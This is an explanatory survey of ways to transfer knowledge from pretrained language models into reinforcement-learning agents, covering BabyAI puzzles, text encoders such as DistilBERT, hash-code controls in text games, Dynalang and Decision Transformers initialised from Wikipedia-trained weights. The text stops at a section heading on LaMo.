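# Transferring knowledge from pretrained language models into reinforcement-learning agents: design choices and reported failures

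## Language models, reinforcement learning and the ways of joining them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. A pretrained language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text on a very large corpus before using it for anything else. An agent that starts from nothing may need a huge number of attempts to discover a simple fact, such as that keys open doors. A language model has picked up many such facts from text, but its original training did not involve acting in an environment and observing the results. For some years researchers have tried to transfer the model's knowledge to the agent, with mixed results.

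### The red door

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of puzzles that other researchers in this field later used. An agent stands on a grid among balls, boxes, keys and doors of various colours. At each step it sees the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it and a short written instruction, then picks one of six actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop, or toggle, which opens a door.

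Suppose the instruction is to open the red door, and the door is locked. The agent has to find the red key, the only colour that fits, then pick it up, carry it to the door and toggle the door open. The instruction doesn't mention a key. Any reward comes at the end and equals 1 − 0.9n/N, where n is the number of steps taken and N the number allowed, so it ranges from nearly 1 for a quick solution to little more than 0.1 for a slow one. An agent that fetches the right key but runs out of time gets zero, the same as an agent that made no progress.

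*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) rewrote the puzzles as text in a version called BabyAI-Text, which includes the unlocking task. Each observation is a list of sentences giving the visible objects and their distance in steps. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark for language-model agents, later included five BabyAI-Text tasks, which BALROG's makers expected to be relatively easy.

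### The reinforcement-learning loop

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the loop that all standard reinforcement-learning algorithms share. The agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward and the next state. These four items make up one transition, and the agent uses transitions to update its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The policy is usually a probability distribution over actions, π(a|s), and in modern agents a neural network computes it. In the grid world, the agent never sees the whole state, since the key may lie behind the agent, so it must rely on partial observations and some memory of earlier ones.

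The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one attempt at the task). Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to reach it sooner. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from state s. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on.

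An agent with accurate Q-values needs no separate policy, because it can simply take the action with the highest value. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan described in 1992, estimates those values from experience. After each transition from s to s′ with reward r, it applies this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The bracketed term is the target minus the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference the update adds to the old estimate.

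If every value starts at zero, α = 0.5 and opening the red door gives a simplified reward of 1, the updates change nothing until the door first opens, because every reward and every next value is 0. On the first success, the value of toggling at the door with the key in hand rises to 0.5. On the second success along the same path, the value of the action just before it rises to 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.25. Each further success carries value back one more step, so if the agent picked up the key nine steps before the end, that action first gets credit on the tenth success. Modern agents replay old transitions from a buffer, which spreads value faster, but replay doesn't help until the buffer contains a success.

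Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to a better return than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, depends just as much on the agent reaching a first success.

In online reinforcement learning, the setting described so far, the agent collects transitions with its latest policy, learns from them, and collects more. Offline reinforcement learning trains the agent on a fixed set of recorded episodes, without any contact with the environment. Levine and colleagues motivate this by noting that new experience is expensive to collect in robotics and can be dangerous to collect in driving or medicine. They name distributional shift as a central difficulty, because the trained policy reaches situations that the recordings do not cover, where the agent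 had no chance to try actions and correct its estimates. If nobody in the recordings ever fetches a key, the agent cannot learn to do so from the recordings alone. The simplest use of recorded data, behaviour cloning, ignores rewards and trains the network to copy the recorded actions.

### Why chance rarely opens the door

In one of the test situations that Carta and colleagues wrote, a locked purple door is three steps ahead and two to the right, and the matching key is two steps to the left. An agent can solve it in twelve actions. If it picks uniformly among six actions, it produces any particular sequence of twelve about once in 2.2 billion tries. That figure overstates the difficulty, because many longer sequences also work. Still, random actions succeed much less often as tasks gain steps. The random agent in the same study completed 30% of episodes that asked it to go to an object,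 and 5% of those that asked it to pick up one object and then another. In the original BabyAI version of the unlocking level, a maze of nine rooms, even the platform's hand-written solver takes 81.6 steps on average.

Agents learn slowly even when the task has no locked door. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained agents with PPO until they succeeded in 99% of episodes. Walking to a red ball among distracting objects took between 261,000 and 334,000 episodes, and putting one object next to another took 2.2 to 2.7 million. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) improved the network and cut the number of episodes needed by up to a factor of three, which would still leave about 700,000 for the second task at best.

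The agent at the red door doesn't know that keys open doors, a fact that is common in ordinary text. A network that predicts text well has to give "key" a high probability after "she unlocked the door with her". If the agent could use that regularity, it would head for keys before it had ever opened a door, and it would first succeed much sooner. Text is a less reliable source for the rule that the key's colour must match the door's, since that is more a convention of games than of real locks.

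Even if the fact is somewhere in the weights, the model may not use it. Carta and colleagues trained a language model with 780 million parameters in this world for 1.5 million steps. It mastered going to objects and picking them up, but in that many steps it did not learn to associate the locked door with a key.

### What a language model learns

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-style models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. Over billions of examples, training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. The model writes by producing a token, appending it to the text and repeating. It can also score a piece of text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so it can rank candidate next actions such as "pick up" and "go forward".

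*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google's T5 was trained to fill gaps in text. The procedure removes 15% of the tokens at random and puts a distinct placeholder in each gap, and the model learns to write out the missing pieces. For example, the procedure might drop "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". The model receives the rest and has to produce the two fragments, each behind its placeholder. T5 also takes text as input and produces text as output for every later task, including translation, classification and numerical ratings, which it writes as strings such as "2.6".

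The two designs also differ in which tokens can influence which. In a decoder-only model such as GPT, the internal representation of each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. T5 has an encoder, in which every input token can influence every other, and a decoder, which uses the encoder's result to write the output one token at a time. If a prompt gives the goal before the observation, T5's encoder can represent "red door" in the goal in a way that reflects a red key mentioned three lines later. A decoder-only model cannot, though its representations of later tokens can combine the two.

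In Raffel and colleagues' comparison, an encoder-decoder scored 83.28 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, while a decoder-only model using the same amount of compute scored 74.70. The encoder-decoder had twice as many parameters, but a version that removed this advantage by sharing weights between the encoder and decoder still scored 82.81. Decoder-only models nevertheless became the de facto standard, according to Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*. They built encoder-decoders from the weights of Google's decoder-only Gemma 2. With 2 billion parameters in each stack, the converted model scored 88.1 on SuperGLUE, a related collection, compared with 75.5 for the original. These results suggest that an encoder is still useful when the goal is good representations of text rather than fluent output.

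A T5 trained only on damaged text is awkward to use as an agent because it has never had to produce natural text. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that every output in this training begins with a placeholder, and addresses the problem by training T5 further on continuing ordinary text. Flan-T5 starts from a T5 adapted in this way and adds instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,836 tasks, some with worked examples in the prompt and some with written-out reasoning. It also reports that Flan-T5 learned a single new task faster than plain T5 and ended at a higher score. Carta and colleagues chose Flan-T5 for their agent because of its instruction tuning and because its weights were easy to obtain.

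### Six routes from model to agent

*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts studies in which a language model helps train an agent by whether the model helps with the reward, the goal or the policy. These studies can be divided more finely, into six routes, by what passes from the model to the agent.

- As a text encoder, the language model turns instructions and descriptions into vectors, and an ordinary agent learns to act on those.
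- As initial weights, its parameters replace the random ones an agent's network would otherwise start from, sometimes for tasks with no words in them at all, as when the network is a Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from past states, past actions and the return still wanted.
- As an imitator, it trains on recorded episodes in which somebody fetches the key, and learns to output the next action.
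- As the policy, it picks every action itself, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts its weights according to the rewards.
- As an adviser, it proposes actions or plans, such as looking for a red key first, and a separate agent learns from them or consults them.
- As a source of rewards, it scores what the agent does, for instance with a small bonus for picking up the red key, so that learning can begin before the door has ever opened.

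Several of these routes change the language model's own weights, and a model with billions of them is expensive to retrain. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, offered a cheaper way. Low-rank adaptation freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable correction:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. For a 2048 by 2048 matrix at rank 8, B and A hold 16,384 numbers each. Together they have 32,768 trained numbers, 128 times fewer than the full matrix's total of about 4.2 million. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. A constant, α/r, scales the correction (this α is unrelated to the learning rate in Q-learning). After training, one can permanently add the scaled correction to W₀, and the model runs as fast as the original. The method cut the memory needed to train GPT-3,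 which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

The saving depends on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task takes only a low-rank change. Hu and colleagues' experiments support this for language tasks, where LoRA matched or beat full retraining, but an agent that has to learn unfamiliar behaviour might need a higher-rank change. Freezing W₀ means that subtracting BA recovers the original weights, but the agent uses the sum W₀ + BA, which may have lost abilities that W₀ had.

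### How to tell that knowledge crossed over

If an agent built on a language model learns to open red doors quickly, this is weak evidence that facts from text caused the fast learning. The network's large size, its particular design, or the weeks its developers may have spent on its settings could also explain the result. Four controls help to separate these explanations.

A random-initialisation control trains the same network in the same way but from random weights, which rules out size and architecture as the cause of any gain from pretraining. When Raffel and colleagues ran this control on T5, the score on the question-answering set SQuAD fell from 80.88 with pretraining to 50.31 without it. On English-to-French translation, which has a very large training set, the score fell from 39.82 to 39.77, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Pretraining helped where task data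 were scarce. An agent that can practise without limit has no such scarcity, so pretraining may barely change its final score. Comparing only final scores can then miss a real gain in sample efficiency, the amount of practice an agent needs to reach a given performance.

The same control exposes negative transfer, where earlier training makes the agent worse. BabyAI provides a clear example, though the pretraining used easier levels rather than text. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues needed 341,000 to 409,000 demonstrations to teach an agent from scratch to go to a named object in a maze. Pretraining in a single room with several objects reduced this to between 183,000 and 216,000, but pretraining in a maze with only one object increased it to between 444,000 and 602,000.

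A fair control with random weights is hard to run. Carta and colleagues' pretrained agent chose actions using the language model's own word probabilities. A copy with the same output over some 32,000 tokens, but with random weights apart from its word embeddings, failed to learn even to walk to an object in the time available. Random copies with a small new output layer for the six actions did better. The pretrained model also learned slowly with the new layer, and took about 250,000 steps to outperform those copies. Part of the gap between pretrained and random agents therefore comes from how well the weights fit the output layer, and the size of that part cannot be measured with a single random copy.

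A comparison with random weights cannot rule out another explanation for the gain. Any long training run on sequences might prepare a network for further learning by giving it weights of a sensible size and general routines such as copying an earlier token, none of which involves a fact about keys. To test this, researchers can pretrain the same network for the same time on scrambled text, or on synthetic sequences from a simple rule, and then train it on the task. If this agent performs as well as the one pretrained on real text, general preparation is enough to explain the gain. Synthetic sequences remove the association between "key" and "unlock", but text with the words shuffled inside each sentence keeps it, and that association may be all the agent needs to open the red door.

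The meaningless-text control changes the agent's input and leaves the pretraining unchanged. The experimenter replaces each word in the instructions and observations with a fixed nonsense string, so that "red key" might become "wug blick" everywhere. The text still contains all the information needed to solve the task, but it no longer connects with anything in the pretraining corpus. If the agent learns just as fast, it was using the words as labels, and their meaning was not the source of its advantage. The strings stay fixed because changing them at random from step to step would destroy information along with meaning, and a drop in performance would then prove very little.

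Comparing a large agent with a small one whose settings were tuned just as thoroughly helps show whether the task was easy or the original baselines were weak. In text worlds, the small agent is usually a Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), which learns values and uses them to score each available action. Carta and colleagues used one with about a million parameters. The agents also need matching inputs. On a trivial task, walking to a red ball in an otherwise empty room, Carta and colleagues found that a small PPO agent given the grid's symbols learned faster than a DRRN of similar size given sentences. The two agents used different algorithms, but Carta and colleagues attributed the difference to the symbols, which already contain the geometry that the DRRN has to extract from words.

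## The language model as a reader of text for an ordinary agent

Using the language model as a text encoder is the lightest of the six routes. The model turns each sentence into a vector, typically a few hundred numbers, that an ordinary agent learns from, and it never proposes an action.

The agent mostly gains information about which sentences are similar. Pretraining tends to give related sentences nearby vectors, so "a crimson key lies here" should land close to "you see a red key", and an agent that has learned the value of picking up the key under one description can apply it under the other. But the part of the agent that values actions still starts from random weights, so an agent at a red door is not initially inclined to look for a key, however well the encoder represents the word "key".

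### How a DRRN scores an action

Most experiments on this route build on the DRRN, the small value-learning network that Carta and colleagues used as a baseline. He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, designed it for games in which the player reads a passage and picks one of a few written options. A standard deep Q-network has one output for each possible action, which is impractical when the options are sentences that change at every step. The DRRN takes the text of the action as an input instead:

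1. One network turns the description of the situation into a vector, h(s).
2. Another network turns each available action into a vector of the same length, h(a).
3. The inner product of the two vectors is the Q-value of that pair: Q(s, a) = h(s) · h(a).
4. The agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where α is a constant, so it favours high values but still tries other options.

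Training is ordinary Q-learning on replayed transitions, and each update adjusts both networks. The same action network processes every action, so an update for one phrase also shifts the scores of phrases that share its words.

The original DRRN had no pretraining and ignored word order. In one scene of the game *Machine of Death*, people in the street look up in terror and flee. The trained network assigned a Q-value of 16.6 to "Look up" and −21.5 to ignoring the alarm and walking on. Its average reward over the whole game was 11.2, compared with 5.2 for the best deep Q-network without separate vectors for state and action text, and 16.0 for experienced human players.

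He et al. argued that the network was extracting meaning, since its reward fell only to 10.5 when two people paraphrased nearly all the actions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the passages describing each situation stayed the same, and about four-fifths of the words in the paraphrases were already in the game's vocabulary. The deep Q-networks also kept their scores, though they had learned far less about the game.

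### DistilBERT as the encoder

Later versions of the DRRN read the words in order with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that updates a memory after each word, and compute the Q-value with another small network instead of an inner product. The GRU also starts from random weights, so the agent has to learn English from the game's rewards. Singh, Singh and Modi (2022), in *Pre-trained Language Models as Prior Knowledge for Playing Text-based Games*, instead used DistilBERT as the encoder. DistilBERT is a compact version of BERT, a Google encoder that learned to fill in missing words. Before using it, they trained it further on about 217,000 pairs of observations and commands from transcripts of people playing 590 games, none of which were test games.

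They tested the agent on 14 games from Jericho, a collection of text adventures written for human players. It beat every earlier agent on four of them: Zork I, Inhumane, Snacktime and Jewel. On most of the others it came second or close to the best, although on Omniquest it scored 4.9 and an older agent scored 16.8. On average it collected 15.7% of the available points, compared with 10.2% for the plain DRRN. The agent trained for less than half as many steps as the agents it was compared with.

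It's hard to say how much of the gain came from pretraining on general text. The transcripts show what experienced players type in such games, and that alone could help. Training a randomly initialized DistilBERT on the same transcripts would have separated the two sources. The agent became a standard point of comparison, and *Learning to Play Like Humans* (2025) still lists it as a baseline next to GPT-4o-mini and other large language models.

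### Random codes in place of words

In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested whether DRRN agents use the meaning of text at all by replacing each text with a vector unrelated to its meaning. A hash function turned the text into an integer, which seeded a random-number generator that produced the vector. The same text always got the same vector, but two texts that differed by one word got unrelated ones. This removes more information than replacing each word with a fixed nonsense string, because it also destroys any resemblance between texts. The vectors stayed fixed throughout training, and only the network that computes Q-values from them learned.

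On 12 Jericho games, after 100,000 steps of training, the agent with random codes averaged 25% of the maximum score and the ordinary DRRN 21%. The agent with random codes scored lower on only one game, Zork I (35.5 points against 39.4). Most of its lead in the average comes from one game, Pentari, where it scored nearly twice as much as the DRRN. Over the other eleven games, their averages are within about half a percentage point of each other. This suggests that removing the meaning made almost no difference to performance.

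Another agent in the same study read only the name of its current location and averaged only 12%. It found high scores about as often as the others on most games but could not repeat them reliably. An agent therefore needs to tell its observations apart, and a random code is enough for that.

The way researchers train and test these agents explains the result. They train each agent repeatedly on one game and score it on that same game. The game is mostly deterministic, so the same texts recur. The simulator also lists the commands that will work at each point, which keeps the number of choices small. In Zork I, a player in the living room should move the rug, which reveals a trap door, and then open the trap door. A person works this out from knowing what rugs and trap doors are. The agent only needs to record that action 0x3a04 in situation 0x6fc has led to points, and after enough episodes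 it has a high Q-value for that pair. If the red door and its key were in the same squares every time, an agent could solve that puzzle the same way without knowing what a key does.

Random codes may have advantages over a GRU. A single word can change what the agent should do. In Zork I, for example, the agent must go underground once it has the lantern, but dies if it goes without it. A GRU may give inventories with and without the lantern nearly the same vector, whereas the hash function gives them completely different ones. Yao and colleagues also suggested that fixed vectors make Q-learning easier, since a text encoder that is still training keeps changing the inputs to the Q-values. The agent that read the text did no better when each episode used a new random seed, with both agents averaging around 17%.

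This result shows that a good score on Jericho is poor evidence of understanding, which affects how to interpret the DistilBERT result. It doesn't show that a pretrained encoder is useless, because the DRRN in this experiment had no pretraining. On the six games that appear in both studies, DistilBERT averaged 21.1% of the maximum score and the agent with random codes averaged 19.4%. That is a small lead over an agent that cannot read the text, though the training runs differed and DistilBERT's may have been shorter.

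### The reply: memory and generalisation

*Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) came out a year after the hash experiment and shares an author with it. It proposes that codes are good for memory, while text is good for generalising across the huge number of slightly different situations and commands.

They kept the DRRN's text encoder and added a hash code for the wider state of the game, built from the names of neighbouring rooms and the latest description of every room visited. The code lets the agent distinguish two visits to the living room that look identical but follow different events elsewhere. The average score on six games rose from 28% for the plain DRRN to 36%. When they removed the text encoder and kept only the state code, the average fell to 21%, and the Zork I score dropped from 51.2 points to 4.1. A perfect state code taken directly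 from the simulator averaged only 22% on its own.

The apparent benefit of reading is less clear because the original agent with random codes scored 34% on the same six games. Gu and colleagues attribute the gap between 34% and 22% to how the codes are assembled. The earlier agent had separate codes for the observation, the inventory and the location, so two situations with the same inventory shared part of their representation. A single code for the whole state changes completely if a window is open instead of shut. The agent evidently needs some overlap between similar situations, and separate codes can provide much of it without any knowledge of English. The text encoder in these experiments also started from random weights, so the results don't show what pretraining would add.

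### Games the agent has not seen

Memorised codes are useless in a new game, so a pretrained encoder ought to matter there. Yao and colleagues ran a small version of this test by freezing the encoders from agents trained on Zork I and training new Q-networks on Zork III for 10,000 steps. The random codes scored about 0.3 points out of 7, and the ordinary DRRN scored less. The reading skills it had learned only from Zork I's rewards did not help in a closely related game. The score was about 1 with an encoder that had also learned to reconstruct the text of each action from the observations before and after it.

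Yin, Weischedel and May (2020), in *Learning to Generalize for Sequential Decision Making*, ran a larger test with BERT. They estimated that training BERT by trial and error would take more than two years on the hardware that trained their small network in three weeks, so they used a small DRRN to explore instead. This teacher trained on 3,960 cooking games for 10 million steps, then played them again while the researchers recorded its Q-value for every available action. BERT, the student, took as input the history of the game and one candidate action, and learned to output the teacher's Q-value for that pair. Each recorded situation gave BERT targets for several actions.

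On cooking games held out from training, the student scored 77% of the available points and the teacher 70%. The same network without pretraining scored 69%, so BERT's pretraining added about 8 points. The student's lead over the teacher was larger on treasure hunts, a genre neither had been trained on. The student scored 57%, the teacher 33%, and random play 16%.

One of the treasure hunts resembles the red-door task. The player has four kinds of key and must match them to locked containers. The teacher kept locking and unlocking the same box, while the BERT student opened the containers in the right order. Cooking games contain nothing about keys, so this is some of the most direct evidence on this route that a fact from ordinary text reached an agent, though it comes from only one game. A small student without a pretrained language model also scored 46% on the treasure hunts. Yin and colleagues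 attributed this to its uncertainty, which made it act more randomly, and in these games a wrong move only wastes time.

*On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) compared encoders more directly. Its agents had to put objects where they belong in simulated houses, and some test games included objects absent from training. In the table below, GloVe is an older method that assigns each word a single pretrained vector. ALBERT and RoBERTa are relatives of BERT, used with their weights frozen. Scores are fractions of the maximum.

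| Encoder | Vocabulary seen in training | New vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Random hash codes | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| GloVe | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| ALBERT, frozen | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, frozen | 0.70 | 0.53 |

With familiar words, random codes did as well as GloVe and nearly as well as the transformers. With new words, the random codes' performance fell sharply, while ALBERT's hardly dropped, as one would expect if ALBERT represents an unfamiliar object much like similar ones that the agent has already handled. GloVe provided more than half of ALBERT's advantage over the random codes, so much of the benefit comes from information about which words are similar and doesn't require a large model.

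Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues (2021) reported less encouraging results on *SILG*, a broader benchmark that puts five environments behind a common interface and tests agents on instances that differ from the training ones. They added recent improvements, including a pretrained language model, to a shared agent one by one. Many of these improvements brought no significant gain outside the environment they were designed for.

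### Should the encoder keep learning?

A designer can freeze the encoder or train it with the agent, and the two studies with BERT-like models reached opposite conclusions about which is better. When Yin and colleagues froze all of BERT except its final pooling layer, the score on cooking games fell from 77% to 26%. Training the last transformer layer as well raised it to 61%. Gruppi and colleagues found that agents with frozen encoders learned faster and reached higher scores, while those whose encoders were updated using the rewards did substantially worse.

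The damage that fine-tuning does to a language model's representations of words is called semantic degeneration. In Zork I, the phrases "bloody axe" and "kitchen" occur close together early in a sequence that earns points, and fine-tuning RoBERTa moved their vectors closer together. The association is useful in that game but wrong nearly everywhere else. Fine-tuning also changes the vector for the same observation from one episode to the next, so the Q-network's inputs keep changing while it learns.

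The studies probably disagree because their training signals differed so much. Yin's student learned from 10 million recorded situations with fixed targets from a finished teacher, which is close to the supervised learning normally used to fine-tune BERT. Gruppi's agents learned from 100 episodes of their own play in the household games, with targets that depended on their own changing estimates. Gruppi's frozen encoders also fed a trainable GRU, whereas Yin's most restricted version could train little more than a pooling layer and an output layer. Freezing seems safer when the agent learns online from sparse rewards, provided the layers above the encoder have enough capacity.

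### Dynalang: reading in order to predict

The agents described so far learn from text only through reward, which may be a poor training signal for language. If someone tells a household robot that the bowls are already away, the right response depends on whether the robot is cleaning up or serving dinner, but the sentence is a much more direct clue to what the robot will find in the cupboard. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents Dynalang, an agent built around this observation.

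Dynalang extends DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model, meaning a network that predicts what will happen next, and practises inside it. At each step the agent receives one image and one token of text. An encoder compresses both into a code z, and a recurrent network predicts the next code, ẑ, from the previous code, its memory and the last action. Part of the training loss penalises bad predictions:

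L = 0.5 · max(1, KL[z ‖ ẑ])

KL measures how far the predicted distribution over codes is from the actual one, and the floor of 1 keeps training from focusing on errors that are already small. Other terms train the model to reconstruct the image and text from the code, and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The agent then learns its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps. If the text mentions a book in the bedroom and the agent later sees one there, the model learns the connection even without a reward.

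An agent can receive text as plain token identities, for which it learns vectors from scratch, or as vectors from T5-small, a pretrained language model with 60 million parameters. In HomeGrid, a simulated house with tasks such as finding objects and opening bins, Lin and colleagues gave their agent, Dynalang, plain tokens. Dynalang scored higher with hints about where things were or how a bin opened. R2D2, a standard agent without a world model, scored lower with the extra text than without it. Dynalang's improvement came from learning by prediction, without pretrained knowledge.

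T5 matters in Messenger, a game in which the agent reads a short manual to find out which character holds a message, which one should receive it and which is an enemy. The manual uses many names for each character, and the characters appear on the grid as arbitrary symbols. T5 can therefore help the agent with synonyms, but not with working out which symbol stands for which character. On the easiest stage, Dynalang with vectors learned from scratch beat several designs that fed T5's output into the same world model in other ways, including one that fine-tuned T5. On the second stage, without training on the first, Dynalang did poorly with plain tokens and much better with T5 vectors.

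Lin and colleagues then pretrained the world model on text, with blank images and no actions. Pretraining on a small amount of text from Messenger manuals closed much of the gap with the agent that used T5. Pretraining on two million short children's stories, about 500 million tokens, took the agent past the T5 version. They attribute the improvement to the agent's own recurrent network learning how text unfolds, whereas T5 supplies only the vectors. They used only these two corpora, so some of the gain could come from training the network on any long sequences, even scrambled text.

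The survey *World Models* (2026) credits Dynalang with the founding insight that language understanding and prediction can share one objective. It also describes a later system, LIMT, which feeds task descriptions encoded by the pretrained model Sentence-BERT to both the world model and the policy. With the same amount of practice, LIMT's success rate was about 30% higher than that of agents without a world model. This comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

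### Recent comparisons with other features

*Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) measured the quality of the vectors without running an agent. The test used 300 game situations, with each of three actions being the best choice in 100 of them, and checked whether a situation's nearest neighbours had the same best action. When a language model had first enriched the descriptions, the nearest neighbour by sentence embedding had the same best action more than 95% of the time. A DRRN encoder trained for 70,000 frames was only modestly better than an untrained one. This supports the view that learning to read from rewards is slow, though the enrichment may have contributed to the embeddings' result by stating what mattered in each situation.

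Outside games, text can be a worse format than numbers for describing a state. Zhu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Language Representations in Auto-Bidding*, studied software that sets bids for online advertisements. They described each state in a short text, with details such as the remaining budget and time, and encoded it with a frozen language model of half a billion parameters. They then fitted a linear model to predict the recorded bid from the embedding. The embeddings explained 12% of the variation in bids (an R² of 0.121), whereas the original numbers explained 88%. Random vectors and embeddings shuffled among the states explained none.

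The shuffled control shows that the embeddings carry information about the state, but a simple word count might carry it too, so the result is only weak evidence about what pretraining contributes. A phrase like "pValue: High" also loses the precision that a bid depends on. Appending the embeddings to the numbers made the predictions worse, lowering R² from 0.880 to 0.850. A cross-attention layer, which can learn when to ignore the text, raised it to 0.886. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the numbers in their final agent, a Decision Transformer, and added separate text embeddings for the campaign's goal, recent history and suggested strategy.

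## Language-model weights as the starting point for control without language

A text encoder can only help an agent that receives text, and many control problems involve none. For example, the controller for a simulated robot leg receives joint angles and speeds, and outputs torques. Several studies report that the leg hops better if the controller's network starts from weights trained to predict Wikipedia articles, even though Wikipedia doesn't contain sequences like these.

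This approach transfers only the weights of the transformer's inner layers from the language model to the agent. Engineers replace the layer that turns words into vectors with new layers that accept numbers. Any gain must therefore come from general preparation rather than from knowledge of facts, such as that keys open doors. That preparation could be skills for handling sequences, or just weights that are easier to train than random ones. If easier training is the explanation, it should be possible to get the same benefit with much less compute.

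### The Decision Transformer

Most experiments on this route use the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It turns offline reinforcement learning into a prediction problem much like GPT's. Each recorded episode becomes one long sequence:

τ = (R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …)

Here sₙ is the state at step n and aₙ is the action. R̂ₙ is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from step n to the end of the episode. If a three-step episode has rewards of 3, 2 and 4, its returns-to-go are 9, 6 and 4.

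Training works as follows:

1. Three small linear layers, one each for returns, states and actions, turn the numbers into vectors of the width that the transformer expects. The three vectors from one time step share the same position code.
2. The transformer processes the vectors in order, as a decoder-only language model processes tokens.
3. After each state, an output layer predicts the next action, âₙ.
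4. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and recorded actions, L = Σ ‖aₙ − âₙ‖².

This is behaviour cloning with one extra input, the return (total reward) over the rest of the episode. The network can learn from recordings of mixed quality what good and bad episodes each look like. To run the trained agent, its operator enters a high target return, and the program subtracts each reward from the target after every step. An agent with a target of 9 that receives a reward of 3 continues with a target of 6.

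The Decision Transformer doesn't estimate values, so it doesn't have to pass credit for a success back one step at a time, as Q-learning does. In a successful recording of the red-door puzzle, the only reward comes at the end, so every step has the same high return-to-go, including the one where the agent picks up the key. The Decision Transformer also has the same kind of inner layers as GPT-2, so one can copy GPT-2's weights straight into it.

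### Starting from Wikipedia

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tried this with GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and ChibiT, a language model they built. ChibiT is the same size as the standard Decision Transformer, with three layers and vectors of 128 numbers, so its size can't explain any improvement over that network. They trained it for six hours on just over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia.

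They added two terms to the loss:

L = L_action + λ₁L_cos + λ₂L_LM

The first addition, L_cos, rewards each input vector for pointing in nearly the same direction as some word vector from the language model. The pretrained layers have only processed words, so this term is meant to make the vectors for joint angles resemble word vectors. Comparing every input with the whole vocabulary would be slow, so the method groups the word vectors into clusters and compares inputs with the cluster centres. The second addition, L_LM, trains the network to keep predicting text. The weights on both terms fall to zero within the first 5,000 of 100,000 training steps.

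The main tests came from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline learning. Its simulated robots include HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (a single leg) and Walker2d (a walking pair of legs). Each has a "medium" set of recordings from a partly trained policy, a "medium-replay" set recorded during that policy's training, and a "medium-expert" set that adds expert recordings to the medium ones. On the benchmark's scale, random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

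Averaged over these nine sets, the Decision Transformer scored 74.7, ChibiT 78.3 and GPT-2 80.1. More than half of GPT-2's total gain came from Hopper. The language-model weights also helped a little on Atari video games, with 1% of a large set of recordings. ChibiT raised the Pong score from 106.1 to 112.3, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. It raised the Qbert score from 15.4 to 22.3, but Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) scored 104.2 there. CQL is a form of Q-learning for offline data that lowers its estimates for actions missing from the recordings.

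Reid and colleagues also reported that training was three to six times faster. On Walker2d, the Decision Transformer took 3 hours 14 minutes to come within two points of its best score, while ChibiT took 43 minutes and GPT-2 took 1 hour 27 minutes. Across the three robots, the listed times make ChibiT a little over four times faster than the Decision Transformer and GPT-2 a little over two times faster. Reid and colleagues foresaw a future in which "everyone should use a pre-trained language model for offline RL".

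The evidence for this broad claim was thin. Each score is an average over three training runs with different random seeds. The Decision Transformer's locomotion scores came from its original paper, and the timing test compared two separate implementations, so code differences could explain part of either result.

A further test seemed to show that language in particular was responsible. ImageGPT has GPT-2's architecture and learned from about as many tokens, but its tokens were pixels. Agents that started from its weights averaged 3.7 on the nine sets, and on Walker2d some did worse than an agent acting at random.

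### LaMo

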